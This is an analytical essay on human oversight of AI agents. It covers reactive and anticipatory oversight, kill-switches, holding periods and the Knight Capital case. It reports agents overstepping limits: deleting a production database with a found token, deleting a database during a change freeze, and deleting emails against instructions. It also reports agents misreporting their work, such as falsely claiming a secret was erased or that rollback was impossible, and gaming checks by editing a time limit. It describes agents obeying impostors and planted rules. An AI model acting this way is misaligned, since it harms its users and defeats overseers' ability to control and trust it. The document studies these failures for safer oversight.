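# Whether reactive oversight of AI agents is enough, and how to limit in advance what they may do

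## What it means to oversee an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by planning and taking actions through software tools, with little or no human approval at each step. A chatbot leaves the user to act on its answers, but an agent built on the same language model can look up records, write emails and send money itself. Human oversight of an agent is the work people do to limit the risks of these actions. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk.

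Most oversight is reactive. A person watches what the system does and corrects it, either while there is still time to stop an action or later, by reviewing the record. Several researchers now argue that this is not enough for agents, because they act too fast for people to step in, too opaquely for people to judge, and too often for people to check. These researchers say people must also set in advance which decisions an agent may make. How far this argument holds depends on what a person can do to an agent at each stage of its work.

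### From a task to a trajectory

A hypothetical company uses an agent to pay its suppliers' invoices. Someone in the finance department configures the agent and writes its instructions. The agent then reads each incoming invoice, looks up the purchase order in a database, compares the two amounts, emails the supplier about any difference, reads the reply and sends the payment. Each step by which the agent affects something outside itself is an *action*. Nearly every action is a tool call, which is a request the agent sends to another piece of software, such as the database, mail server or payment system in this example. A database lookup counts as an action even though it changes almost nothing. The whole sequence, from the invoice to the payment, is the agent's *trajectory*.

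The company runs 50 copies of the agent around the clock, and each copy makes 40 tool calls an hour, for a total of 2,000 calls an hour or 48,000 a day. One call in 200 is a payment, or 240 a day. One call in 1,000 does harm unless somebody corrects it, or 48 a day. A person needs 2 minutes to check a call. These figures are hypothetical, but claims like "too fast" and "too many" are hard to test without numbers.

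The company is the agent's *principal*, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. In the AI Act's terms, the company is also the *deployer*, because it uses the system under its own authority, and the firm that developed the agent and put it on the market is the *provider*.

Trajectories matter because an agent can go wrong without any one action being wrong. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, imagine an agent that manages a research-group leader's correspondence and declines meetings for her. Each refusal has a decent reason, such as a clash in her calendar, a person she doesn't know or a marginal topic. But over a week, the refusals fall disproportionately on students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The group leader would object to this pattern if she saw it, yet she might well have approved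 every refusal if she had reviewed them one at a time. The case is a thought experiment, so it isn't evidence of how often agents fail in this way, but it shows that checking each action separately can miss a problem in the trajectory.

### Supervisory control

Engineers faced a version of this problem long before language models existed. In power stations and aircraft, computers took over moment-to-moment control, and the people who had done it by hand became the computers' supervisors. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) reports on a workshop where nine specialists tried to work out how to study this new job, called supervisory control. It compares the job to managing staff, where the supervisor gives general directives and the subordinates turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary.

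The human supervisor's work runs in a cycle of five steps: planning the task, instructing the computer, monitoring it as it carries out the instructions, intervening where necessary, and learning from the experience so as to plan better. Monitoring and small adjustments form a fast inner loop, learning and planning a slow outer one. (The wording varies. Baum and colleagues write "teach" for "instruct", and a list from HFES, the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, has diagnosing as a sixth function.)

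Two remarks in the workshop report closely resemble arguments in the present debate. The first is that the supervisor of such a system cannot be aware of all its events at once and, even with full access to the information, may be unable to take in everything relevant to a decision. The second concerns nuclear plants, where an extreme abnormality triggered the main safeguards electronically and the operators took the follow-up actions. Someone had chosen those safeguards in advance, and they took effect without waiting for anyone to act.

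Baum and colleagues map Sheridan's five functions onto three phases of an agent's work. Planning and teaching belong to the specification phase, before the agent starts. Monitoring and intervening belong to the action phase. Learning belongs to the inspection phase, after the agent has delivered a result or failed. Baum and colleagues argue that the more a process runs by itself, the less a person can monitor it without defeating the purpose of automating it. They add that people monitor badly over long periods because their attention drifts. Supervision therefore has to shift mainly to the phases before and after the action.

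As they admit, Sheridan's framework does not fit AI agents perfectly, because it was developed around physical systems with a clear ground truth. A gauge shows whether a boiler is too hot, but nothing in the payments system shows whether the company would have wanted a given payment.

### Gates, switches and limits set in advance

The usual phrase "human in the loop" does little to distinguish these positions, because people use it both for an annotator who labels training examples and for a manager who could in theory overrule a hiring recommendation. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) drop the loop metaphor and ask a causal question instead, namely whether the process would still produce an output if the person did nothing.

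A person is in the loop if the process would not produce its output without their contribution. Baum and Laux call this position constitutive and compare it to a gate. The plainest example for an agent is an *approval gate*, where an action cannot take effect until a person agrees. A person is on the loop if the process would produce its output anyway, but they can prevent, change or override it. Baum and Laux call this position corrective and compare it to a switch, which can redirect a process that runs without it.

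An older scale of levels of automation shows how easy it is to miss the difference between requiring approval and allowing a veto. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto and then goes ahead. The scale treats this as one more increase in machine authority, but if the human doesn't respond, the computer does nothing at level 5 and acts at level 6. For anyone setting up oversight of payments, what happens when the human doesn't respond is probably the first thing to find out about a product that advertises human approval.

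Baum and Laux then classify correction by timing. In *synchronous* correction, or *live monitoring*, a person watches the system at work and can stop or change an output before it takes effect. In *asynchronous* correction, or *review after the fact*, a person reviews logs daily or weekly and can change only the system's future behaviour, for instance by adjusting its parameters. In *anticipatory* correction, a person acts before the system operates, setting the constraints and authorisations within which it will decide. The agent's *permitted space* is the set of actions and sequences of actions that those limits allow.

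Applied to the payments agent, the four positions look like this:

| Position | What a person does | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Approval gate | A clerk confirms each payment before the bank receives it | This payment |
| Live monitoring | A clerk watches a queue in which payments wait ten minutes, and can cancel any of them | This payment, if the clerk acts in time |
| Review after the fact | An auditor reads yesterday's log and corrects the configuration | Later payments |
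| Anticipatory oversight | The finance manager decides that the agent may pay only against a matching order and up to a fixed sum | Every payment until someone revises the limit |

Oversight is live if a person can still intervene before an AI agent's outputs take effect, even if the agent produced them hours earlier. Baum and Laux therefore class batch review before release as "synchronous with latency". For example, if the company held its 240 daily payments until the evening and a clerk reviewed them then, the clerk would still be overseeing them live. By Baum and Laux's own test, though, the classification also depends on what happens if the clerk goes home early. If the payments go out anyway, the clerk's role is to stop payments when necessary. If they wait for a signature, the clerk's role is to approve them, and "synchronous" is the wrong category.

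Their main illustration of the anticipatory mode is a self-driving car. The car asks its driver to confirm a lane change, so the driver is a gate. It picks its own route around traffic unless the driver overrides it, so for routing the driver is a switch. Emergency braking is over before any driver could react. But if the driver can adjust the brakes' sensitivity or trigger distance beforehand, perhaps within a range fixed by law, the driver still shapes what the car will do in an emergency.

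Baum and Laux argue that anticipatory correction differs from design, even though every design choice also constrains later behaviour. Anticipatory correction targets a live process in a particular deployment and, most importantly, lets a person inspect how the system behaved and revise the constraint. A setting that nobody can revisit during the system's life is design. On this definition, a company that sets its agent's limits once and never reviews them has stopped overseeing the agent.

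### The claim about agents

Live monitoring and review after the fact are both *reactive oversight* because in each, Baum and Laux write, the person asks "was this decision acceptable?" In *anticipatory oversight*, the person asks "is the space of permissible decisions adequately constrained?" From this difference they conclude that agents' speed, opacity and scale "may render reactive oversight modes insufficient" while the anticipatory mode stays viable.

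The three objections come from that sentence, which is an assertion. Baum and Laux wrote a taxonomy, tested nothing in it, and left the fuller development to later work. In that later work, Baum and colleagues argue that oversight faces a dilemma. If a person intervenes on individual actions, the agent loses the autonomy for which the principal deployed it, but intervening only on aggregate patterns comes too late for harms that show up only as a pattern. The argument is good, but its strength depends on facts it doesn't include, such as how long a harmful action takes to become irreversible or what share of actions a person needs to see.

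*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reaches the same concern from a different starting point. It states that effective oversight is difficult in practice when agents work at superhuman speed and scale, especially when several agents interact, and that emergency kill-switches and rollbacks might fail. Oversight can also be expensive enough to undo the commercial case for the agent. These claims also rest on reasoning about what agents are like.

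*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) starts from similar facts but gives nearly the opposite advice. Agents are flexible by design, so nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions they might take or every way they might fail, and thorough testing of multi-step behaviour costs more than most deployers can afford. Reviewing outputs afterwards also misses errors. The paper concludes that people have to assess an agent's actions as it takes them.

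If nobody can list the possible sequences, then whoever writes limits in advance can't foresee them all either, and showing that reactive oversight fails is not enough to show that anticipatory oversight works. This is easy to miss in the braking example because braking has only a few parameters and everyone knows what they do. An agent with access to email, a database and a payment system is much harder to predict.

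Baum and colleagues have a partial reply. Their "normative agenda" is a written, revisable statement of what the agent should pursue and avoid, and the principal does not have to make it complete. It includes *escalation triggers*, conditions under which the agent must stop and hand the decision to a person. The limits would bring back reactive oversight at chosen moments, and inspection would show where the limits were wrong. On this account, each kind of oversight depends on the other, a claim that is more modest than the taxonomy's and, I think, more defensible.

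### Where the vocabulary is unsettled

Baum and Laux reserve the word "oversight" for people in a corrective position, outside the process they watch. By this strict definition, an approval gate is not reactive oversight, because a clerk who must click "approve" on every payment is part of the process. If the clerk clicks without looking, nobody is overseeing the payments, even though the company has a gate. Much of the literature nevertheless counts gates as reactive, and Baum and colleagues themselves treat both in-the-loop and on-the-loop models as reactive. This looser usage is practical because a person at a gate also responds to an action the agent has already chosen, so the objections from speed, opacity and scale apply to gates as well.

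The errors a person can catch depend on when the agent asks for approval. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a later tool call. For example, a manager who approves "settle this week's invoices" never sees the account number. The paper adds that if the agent asks only after it has done something irreversible, the person has been notified but has no control over the action.

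A larger disagreement concerns the word "oversight" itself. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, use "control" for operational measures that people take before or during operation to prevent failures, and "oversight" for what happens afterwards or in policy and governance. They call the two together "supervision". In their terms, a payment limit that software enforces is control, whereas Baum and Laux would call setting that limit anticipatory oversight. Confusingly, Manheim and Homewood also use the term "anticipatory" oversight, but for reviews that find failures after they occur and so give managers a reason to prevent the next one.

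The difference is partly one of substance, because Manheim and Homewood hold that control in advance is sufficient without human oversight only if the designer formalises all the relevant systems and scenarios. Engineers routinely do this for fuel injectors, which run too fast for anyone to oversee. Manheim and Homewood think such controls are impossible to design, at least with present methods, when the context changes or the scope of action is unbounded.

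### What makes oversight effective

In the summer of 2025, a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings, brought together computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers to agree on what human oversight is. Its report, *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), defines oversight as people monitoring AI-supported tasks and intervening in them, typically at runtime, to mitigate risks sufficiently. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) adds that oversight is deliberate, meaning that an organisation assigns it to particular people and trains them for it, and that it often spreads over several roles. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harms less likely and less severe.

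So a company cannot show that its oversight works just by having a person watch a dashboard. The definition also leaves it slightly unclear whether setting limits in advance counts as oversight, since monitoring and intervening are what a reactive overseer does. The word "typically" leaves some room for it, and Baum and colleagues argue that setting limits, inspecting the results and revising the limits is oversight in the full sense.

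The seminar took its conditions for effective oversight from earlier work by Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. According to them, a person oversees a system effectively if and only if the person meets four conditions:

- *Causal power*: the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work gives none.
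- *Epistemic access*: the person knows enough about the situation, including which risk is imminent and which action would avert it.
- *Self-control*: the person can decide on a course of action and follow it through, which requires staying attentive.
- *Fitting intentions*: the person actually wants to mitigate the risk.

All four come in degrees, and how much of each is enough depends on the setting. The Dagstuhl report repeats them, but this is not independent confirmation, because Sterz, Baum and Langer worked on the 2024 paper and were also in the seminar group that discussed the definition.

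The conditions help identify what each of the three objections disputes. We match objections to conditions by inference from Sterz and colleagues' definitions and their list of what helps or hinders an overseer; they do not make this match themselves.

Speed first limits the overseer's causal power. Sterz and colleagues give the example of an overwrite option that appears for only a split second, so the person may not manage to press the button. Given a few seconds, the person can press it but may not know whether they should, so speed then limits epistemic access instead. Opacity limits epistemic access directly. The clerk may have ten minutes and a working cancel button and still be unable to tell from the screen why the agent wants to pay this supplier twice.

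A large volume of calls weakens oversight in two ways. Nobody knows anything about the calls that go unopened, which is again a failure of epistemic access, and the person who opens the rest gets worn down. Sterz and colleagues list exhaustion as a threat to self-control, along with automation bias, the habit of accepting a system's output instead of checking it oneself. They describe someone who oversees a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. In the payments example, 999 calls in 1,000 are harmless, so a clerk who checks them in order will spend most days confirming that nothing is wrong.

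None of the objections concerns fitting intentions, though long quiet stretches can erode those too. A conscientious overseer can therefore fail on all three counts, and replacing the clerk with a more dedicated one may change little. Setting limits in advance eases time pressure, since the finance manager can take a week to decide on a rule that will apply in milliseconds. The manager still needs epistemic access, because setting the rule requires knowing enough about invoices that have not yet arrived.

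## Speed and the time left to stop an action

One objection to reactive oversight is that an agent finishes acting before anyone can step in. A deployer can measure whether this is true of a particular agent, and it varies with the kind of action. If a fast agent schedules a payment for next Tuesday, people have days to cancel it, but if a slow agent permanently deletes a file, they have no time to undo it. The deployer therefore has to compare how long an action stays reversible with how long people take to stop it.

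### Measuring the delay

The delay on the human side has three parts. Somebody has to notice that something is wrong, then decide to stop the agent, and then the stop has to take effect. The clock starts at the first faulty action. If the sum is longer than the time until that action becomes irreversible, live monitoring cannot prevent it. Monitoring may still prevent later ones, so when an agent repeats an error, the deployer also needs to know how much harm builds up in the meantime:

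*harm before the stop = actions per minute × total delay in minutes × harm per action*

Suppose one of the 50 copies of the payments agent develops a fault and starts making 10 payments a minute, of 5,000 euros each, to suppliers the company owes nothing. The clerk takes 15 minutes to notice and 5 to decide, and the stop takes 1 minute to work. In those 21 minutes the copy makes 210 payments, and the company loses 1.05 million euros if the bank cannot recall any of them.

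The formula also helps to decide what to improve. A stop button that worked instantly would save one minute, or 50,000 euros, whereas halving the time to notice would save 375,000 euros. The fault should be easy to notice, because the faulty copy makes 10 payments a minute, while all 50 copies together normally make 10 an hour. An alarm on the number of payments could cut the noticing time to about a minute and the loss to 350,000 euros.

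The 15-minute figure holds only if a clerk is at the desk, but the agent runs around the clock. If the fault starts at six in the evening and nobody looks until nine the next morning, the copy can make 9,000 payments worth 45 million euros, if the account holds that much. To get realistic figures, a company can run drills by day and at night, planting a harmless fault in a test copy without warning the people on duty and timing each part of the delay. The slowest result is more useful than the average, since a fault can start at any hour.

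The formula assumes a steady rate and equal harm per action, so it suits a runaway loop but is of little use for ordinary errors. About two of the company's 2,000 calls an hour do harm, which is few enough that a person could stop each one if they knew which calls they were. For a single destructive action, the rate doesn't matter, only whether the delay is shorter than the time until the action becomes irreversible.

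### Knight Capital

Automated stock trading provides one of the best records of people trying to stop a runaway system. Knight Capital was a US brokerage that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, later reconstructed Knight's failure minute by minute in a case that Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

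According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the trouble began with an order router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. In late July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, which still held a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the flag that had once switched that function on. The function had originally stopped sending orders when a counter showed that the customer's order was complete, but Knight moved the counter in 2005 and never retested the function.

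When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server began sending orders and kept sending them. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others. It lost over $460 million on these positions, or roughly $10 million for each minute the fault lasted.

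Knight's staff could have noticed the error before trading opened at 9:30. Between 8:01 and the open, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails that named it, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. At the open, senior staff saw a large position growing in one of the firm's accounts, but they spent most of the 45 minutes working out what to do. The account mixed positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly trace them, and the router went on trading while the technology team looked for the cause. In one attempted fix, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which caused the old function to start up on those servers too.

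The SEC concluded that Knight had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Such guidance lets staff decide faster, because they can stop the system first and look for the cause afterwards. Their willingness to use it probably depends on how much disruption a false alarm causes. If the payments company halts all 50 copies for an hour, about 10 payments go out late. A broker that disconnects has to turn away its customers' orders, so its staff may hesitate until they are sure the system is malfunctioning.

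US law had already required brokers to check orders before they reached the market. The SEC adopted its market access rule, 15c3-5, in November 2010, and brokers had to start complying in July 2011. The rule requires controls reasonably designed to prevent the entry of orders that would exceed preset credit or capital thresholds, or that look erroneous because of their price or size or because they seem to duplicate others. People choose the thresholds, and software has to check orders against them. In the vocabulary used for agents, this is anticipatory oversight with an *enforcement point*, a place in the system where software checks a proposed action and can block it.

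Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the stray trades collected. If the unwanted positions had grown evenly over the 45 minutes, they would have passed that limit within the first second. But Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. Its main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades had happened, raised no automatic alerts and ran late when trading was heavy. The tool did not display the limits either, so whoever was watching had to remember them. Such a limit does not shorten the delay, because it works only if a person notices the breach and decides to act. Knight could have automated the limit, since it already had an automatic shutdown for some strategies of one trading group.

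Knight's staff nevertheless concluded that the firm complied with the rule. They had listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked as intended, but had not considered what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. The SEC also found that the written description of the controls was incomplete and in places inaccurate, and that the chief executive's annual certification did not state that the controls complied with the rule. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

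A single case told by the regulator cannot prove that an automatic limit would have worked, but it weakens the argument that people cannot set useful limits because they cannot foresee every failure. The SEC suggested comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Nobody at Knight would have needed to foresee that a forgotten function would start running on one server, because sending out millions of orders for 212 received would have been wrong whatever the cause. This check is easy for an order router, whose output should match its input, but an agent that negotiates with suppliers by email offers fewer numbers to compare.

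### Agents that deleted data

Knight lost its money through millions of small trades. In the best-known cases where AI agents acted too fast for their users to stop them, the agents took far fewer actions, but each was more destructive.

PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms, lost its main database on 24 April 2026. Its founder, Crane, describes the event in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. A coding agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with credentials. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at the company's cloud provider, Railway. The volume held the live data and the backups stored with it. The deletion took a single request and, by Crane's account, nine seconds.

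Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within 10 minutes, which is quick for a small business on a Friday afternoon but still more than 60 times as long as the deletion took. More attentive staff could not have reacted fast enough to stop it. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* put the resulting outage at 30 hours.

In July 2025 an agent made by Replit, a coding platform, deleted a live database during a test by the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. Fortune (2025) reported that the data covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and that Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes. The only evidence of how long the deletion took is the agent's own message that it had destroyed months of work "in seconds", which is weak evidence. The agent also told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back, but he wrote in a later post, which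 LatestLY reproduced, that the rollback had worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes. Someone who needs to know whether an action is reversible should check the documentation before deployment rather than rely on the agent.

The third case, from February 2026, happened slowly enough for the user to watch. Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest emails to delete or archive, and to do nothing until she told it to, but it deleted hundreds. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her explanation that her inbox was so large that the agent had to compress the text it was working from, and lost her instruction in the process.

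Yue first asked the agent to describe what it was doing, at 6:00 pm according to her screenshots, which Willison (2026) transcribes. She then ordered it to stop twice, in different words, according to Tom's Hardware. Ahmed (2026) recounts in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it. She killed the processes there.

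PC Gamer quoted a reply on X claiming that the word "stop" alone would have been enough, repeated if several tasks were waiting. Shortly afterwards, the developers of OpenClaw released a test version that also accepts "please stop", "do not do that" and several similar phrases. Yue had noticed the problem and decided to act, but then lost time getting the agent to stop, which ought to be the shortest part of the delay. A deployer should test the stop command using the words and device that a worried person would actually use.

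These cases became public because the users posted about them, so they are not evidence of how often agents do this. They show that how long an action can be undone depends heavily on the system that receives the command. Lemkin recovered his data, and PocketOS eventually recovered its data too.

### Why stopping and undoing can fail

*Regulating AI Agents* gives reasons to doubt two traditional emergency tools, the kill-switch and the rollback. A kill-switch shuts a system down when certain events occur, so somebody must specify those events in advance, which is often impossible when an agent is in an unfamiliar situation. A rollback needs a clearly defined safe state to return to, and there may be none after an agent takes an irreversible action.

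The argument about kill-switches applies to fewer cases than it seems to. A trigger can be based on an effect, such as the number of payments per minute, without specifying the cause, and a person with a stop button can react to something nobody predicted. The argument does hold in a case like PocketOS, where the agent sent one valid request and there was no unusual rate to detect.

The problem with rollbacks is harder to solve, because restoring one system can make it inconsistent with every other system the agent has touched. If the payments company restores yesterday's database, it recovers its records but not its money. The restored records also show the invoices paid today as unpaid, so the agent may pay them again. PocketOS had a similar problem when it restored a three-month-old backup. Crane writes that newer customers were missing from the restored database while the separate payment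 service kept billing them.

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or similar procedure that halts them "in a safe state". *Regulating AI Agents* calls it naive to assume that this is technically feasible for agents. It depends a good deal on where in the task the agent stops. The payments agent can halt safely after reading an invoice, because it has not yet sent a payment. But if it halts after the bank has accepted a payment and before the agent has recorded it, the invoice still looks unpaid, and whoever restarts the agent may pay it twice.

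Halting this agent safely therefore takes preparation. The stop should cut off the agent's access to the bank from outside, so that it works even if the model ignores or misreads a message. It also has to cover payments already queued and any other copies of the agent with the same fault. Each payment needs a unique reference so that the bank can recognise and refuse a repeat, and the system needs a log of which steps have finished. A person then has to take over the half-finished work, such as replying to a supplier whom the agent has just promised an answer by noon.

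Even a clean halt only prevents further harm. When Knight's router stopped, the firm still held billions of dollars of unwanted positions that it had to get rid of.

### Buying time

The main reply to the objection from speed is that the people who build and deploy an agent partly choose how much time they have to stop it. At PocketOS, the nine seconds depended on the route used to reach Railway's systems. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that a customer who deleted a volume through the website had 48 hours to undo it, while the same deletion through the programming interface took effect immediately. After the incident, Railway recovered the data and extended the 48-hour window to the programming interface, as Tom's Hardware also reported.

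Abdelwahab describes such a holding period in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*. The system marks the volume with its scheduled deletion time and emails the administrators. If it receives a signal to cancel within 48 hours, it restores the volume. Otherwise, it permanently deletes the data.

A holding period changes the harm formula, because at the moment of the stop only the actions older than the hold have taken effect. The deployer can subtract the hold from the total delay, and if the hold is longer than the delay, nothing is lost, provided that the stop also cancels whatever is waiting. For the faulty copy of the payments agent, the options compare as follows:

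| Change to the set-up | Payments gone | Loss in euros |
|---|---|---|
| None | 210 | 1,050,000 |
| The stop takes effect instantly | 200 | 1,000,000 |
| Payments wait 10 minutes before they leave | 110 | 550,000 |
| An alarm cuts noticing to 1 minute | 70 | 350,000 |
| Each copy can make at most 1 payment a minute | 21 | 105,000 |
| The alarm and the 10-minute wait together | 0 | 0 |

The result in the last row depends on combining two measures, neither of which is enough alone. With the alarm, the total delay is 7 minutes, which is shorter than the wait.

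Holding periods have drawbacks. Railway has to store data that its customers no longer want, and a customer with a good reason to erase something quickly has to wait. Holding periods also take considerable engineering, because they have to cover every way of deleting data, and the agent at PocketOS needed only one that was unprotected. Somebody also has to read the notice in time. A 48-hour period that begins on Friday afternoon ends on Sunday afternoon, so a company that closes for the weekend could see the notice too late. For invoices due in 30 days, a wait of 10 minutes or even a day makes almost no difference, though a supplier who ships only on payment might object.

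With staged commits, the system collects the agent's proposed changes, shows a person what would be different and applies nothing until the person agrees. Railway offers this too. But work stops until someone has looked, and the agent cannot build on the result of a change that has not been applied. The agent at PocketOS also bypassed staging by sending its request directly to the programming interface.

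A company can do much the same with drafts. The payments agent could write its emails during the day for a clerk to release together in the evening. But if the agent needs three exchanges with a supplier to settle a difference, a task that might have taken an hour would take three days. Holding the payments for an evening review is easier on the suppliers, but the clerk would need eight hours to check all 240 at 2 minutes each.

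Slowing the agent down is the least disruptive measure in this example. A normal copy makes about five payments a day, so a limit of one a minute would rarely delay it. The table's figure of 21 payments holds only if the clerk notices the fault as quickly as before, and a slower fault may be harder to notice. A cap on total spending would limit the loss however long the clerk took.

Some actions leave little time to intervene. The deployer can't take back an email once a supplier has read it, so the hold has to come before the email is sent. The same applies to a bank transfer that arrives within seconds. If the agent works on another company's platform, the deployer may be unable to add a hold there and must then put one between the agent and the platform.

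In other settings, the delay itself causes harm. A car that waits before an emergency stop hits the obstacle, and a broker's customers may get a worse price if their orders sit in a queue. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes the same problem in warfare, where AI can cut the time from finding a target to striking it from hours to minutes or even seconds, making it doubtful how much control a person can exercise in real time. When waiting would cause harm, the check has to run at the speed of the system, so people must choose its thresholds beforehand and connect them to something that can block the action.

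## Opacity and what a reviewer can learn from the record

A ten-minute hold on payments helps only if the clerk can tell within ten minutes that a payment is wrong. According to the objection from opacity, the clerk often can't, because nobody can follow how a language model gets from its input to its output. But reviewers usually work from a record instead: the agent's plan, the log of its actions, the state it left the company's systems in, the reasoning it wrote along the way and its final report. How serious the objection is depends on what they can learn from each of these.

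### Goal, plan and execution

An agent can misread its goal, and even a good plan can go wrong in execution. In *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), Passi and Singh use the term *goal-plan-execution gap* for the difference between what the user asked for and what the agent does. The gap exists because the user gives the agent discretion as well as work.

Suppose the payments agent has the goal of paying every valid invoice. Its plan is to find the matching order, compare the amounts and pay if they agree. An invoice cites order 4471, which the agent can't find, so it uses order 4417 from the same supplier, whose amount happens to match the invoice. The goal and the plan are fine and the payment looks ordinary, but the agent made an error in a single lookup.

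Passi had already argued in *Agentic AI has a Human Oversight Problem* (2025) that this gap, together with the difficulty of observing agents and the way audits depend on context, makes effective human oversight of agents infeasible for now. The later fieldwork supports a weaker conclusion. At one of its sites, a computational biology lab that tests agents on ordinary research tasks, scientists did find errors, but only by looking past the result.

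One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have averaged the speeds for each fly and then averaged across the flies. Its figures fell within the lab's tolerance, so they would have passed a check of the output alone. But when the team reviewed the agent's method, they found that it had used one fly to stand in for the whole group. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's average, and a less typical fly would have given a wrong answer.

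The reviewers in this case were experts who knew the correct method and examined the run afterwards. A clerk with ten minutes has less time and probably less expertise.

### Plans and action logs

The plan is the earliest evidence and usually the shortest. A clerk who reads it can catch a misread goal before the agent has done anything, for instance if a plan for paying invoices begins with changing suppliers' bank details. But agents revise their plans when they run into obstacles. Passi and Singh describe a 2024 test by the company Sakana AI of its "AI Scientist", a system for automating research. When experiments exceeded a time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Someone who approved the original plan would probably not have foreseen this, because the obstacle appeared only during the run.

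The action log lists each tool call with its time, inputs and reply. It is good evidence of what the agent did, as long as the software between the agent and its tools writes it. Some agents also keep a diary of their work in files they can edit, and a reviewer should treat it as the agent's own account.

Even a complete log records requests and replies, which may differ from what eventually happens. For example, a bank can accept a payment on Monday and return it on Tuesday. A log can also be very long. Passi and Singh cite a study in which researchers asked Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log was 7,230 words long, which takes about half an hour to read. A user who read it all might still not know why an agent chose a particular tool or dropped a constraint.

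### The agent's report and the state of the system

The agent's own report takes the least time to read, but it can be false. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) document this in a live setting. They ran six agents on OpenClaw, the software behind the deleted emails in Yue's case, each on its own virtual machine. The agents had email, a chat server, persistent memory and unrestricted access to the command line. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with them, sometimes as ordinary users and often trying to break them.

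The paper presents eleven case studies, and ten of them describe failures:

- An agent disabled its own email to protect a stranger's secret.
- Agents carried out instructions from people who were not their owners.
- An agent disclosed bank and medical details.
- Two agents kept up a pointless exchange for at least nine days.
- A researcher filled an owner's mail server without any warning from the agent.
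- The model provider's interface cut off an agent's answers on politically sensitive topics.
- An agent that had made a real mistake gave in to ever larger demands for amends.
- An agent accepted an impostor as its owner.
- An agent followed rules that an outsider had planted.
- An agent spread a false accusation, in a test run after the two weeks.

In the remaining case, one agent taught another to download research papers. The paper also describes five tests in which the agents mostly resisted what the researchers tried.

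The case of the secret shows that an agent's report can differ from what it actually did. A researcher asked an agent called Ash to delete an email containing a made-up password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it proposed resetting the whole email account, and she agreed. Ash then reported that the reset was complete and the secret was gone, but it had only deleted the email set-up on its own machine, which cut off its access to the account. The owner opened the mailbox on the email provider's website and found the message still there.

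The owner learned the truth from the state of the system, but only because he checked the provider's website. If he had inspected the agent's machine instead, he would have found no mail and might have believed the report. For the payments agent, the place to check is the bank's statement. The company's own ledger is weaker evidence if the agent writes the entries. If the agent marked an invoice "paid" when the payment never left, the next copy of the agent would also be misled and would skip the invoice.

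Shapira and colleagues report similar mismatches in several cases, but they wanted to show that such failures exist and did not estimate how common they are. They also used early software that often malfunctioned. A company therefore can't use the study to estimate how often its agent will claim to have made a payment that it hasn't, but the study shows that an agent's report of completing a task doesn't prove that it did.

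The state of the system is also an incomplete record of what an agent did. When Ash sent a list of 124 emails to a researcher who was not its owner, the mailbox would have looked the same before and after, because disclosing information doesn't change it. Unrequested changes are easy to miss too. When asked to monitor a file, Ash declared the set-up complete and left two scripts running with no stopping condition. A reviewer who checked only the file would not have found them.

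### How far to trust written reasoning

Before they act, many models write out intermediate reasoning, which researchers call a *chain of thought*. This part of the record bears most directly on why the agent did something. If the payments agent writes that order 4471 is missing and that it will use 4417 because the amount is the same, the clerk can spot the error by reading that line.

An explanation that the agent writes afterwards, on request, is weaker evidence than its logs. Passi and Singh, who use "chain of thought" for this kind of explanation, call it a poor substitute for a proper audit trail because it can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. Baum and colleagues compare delegating to an agent with delegating to an employee. A manager can ask an employee whether she sees why something matters and correct her if she doesn't, but the same conversation may not change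 how an agent behaves. In their scheme, the principal inspects the agent's justifications as well as its logs, and where the two conflict, the logs should count for more.

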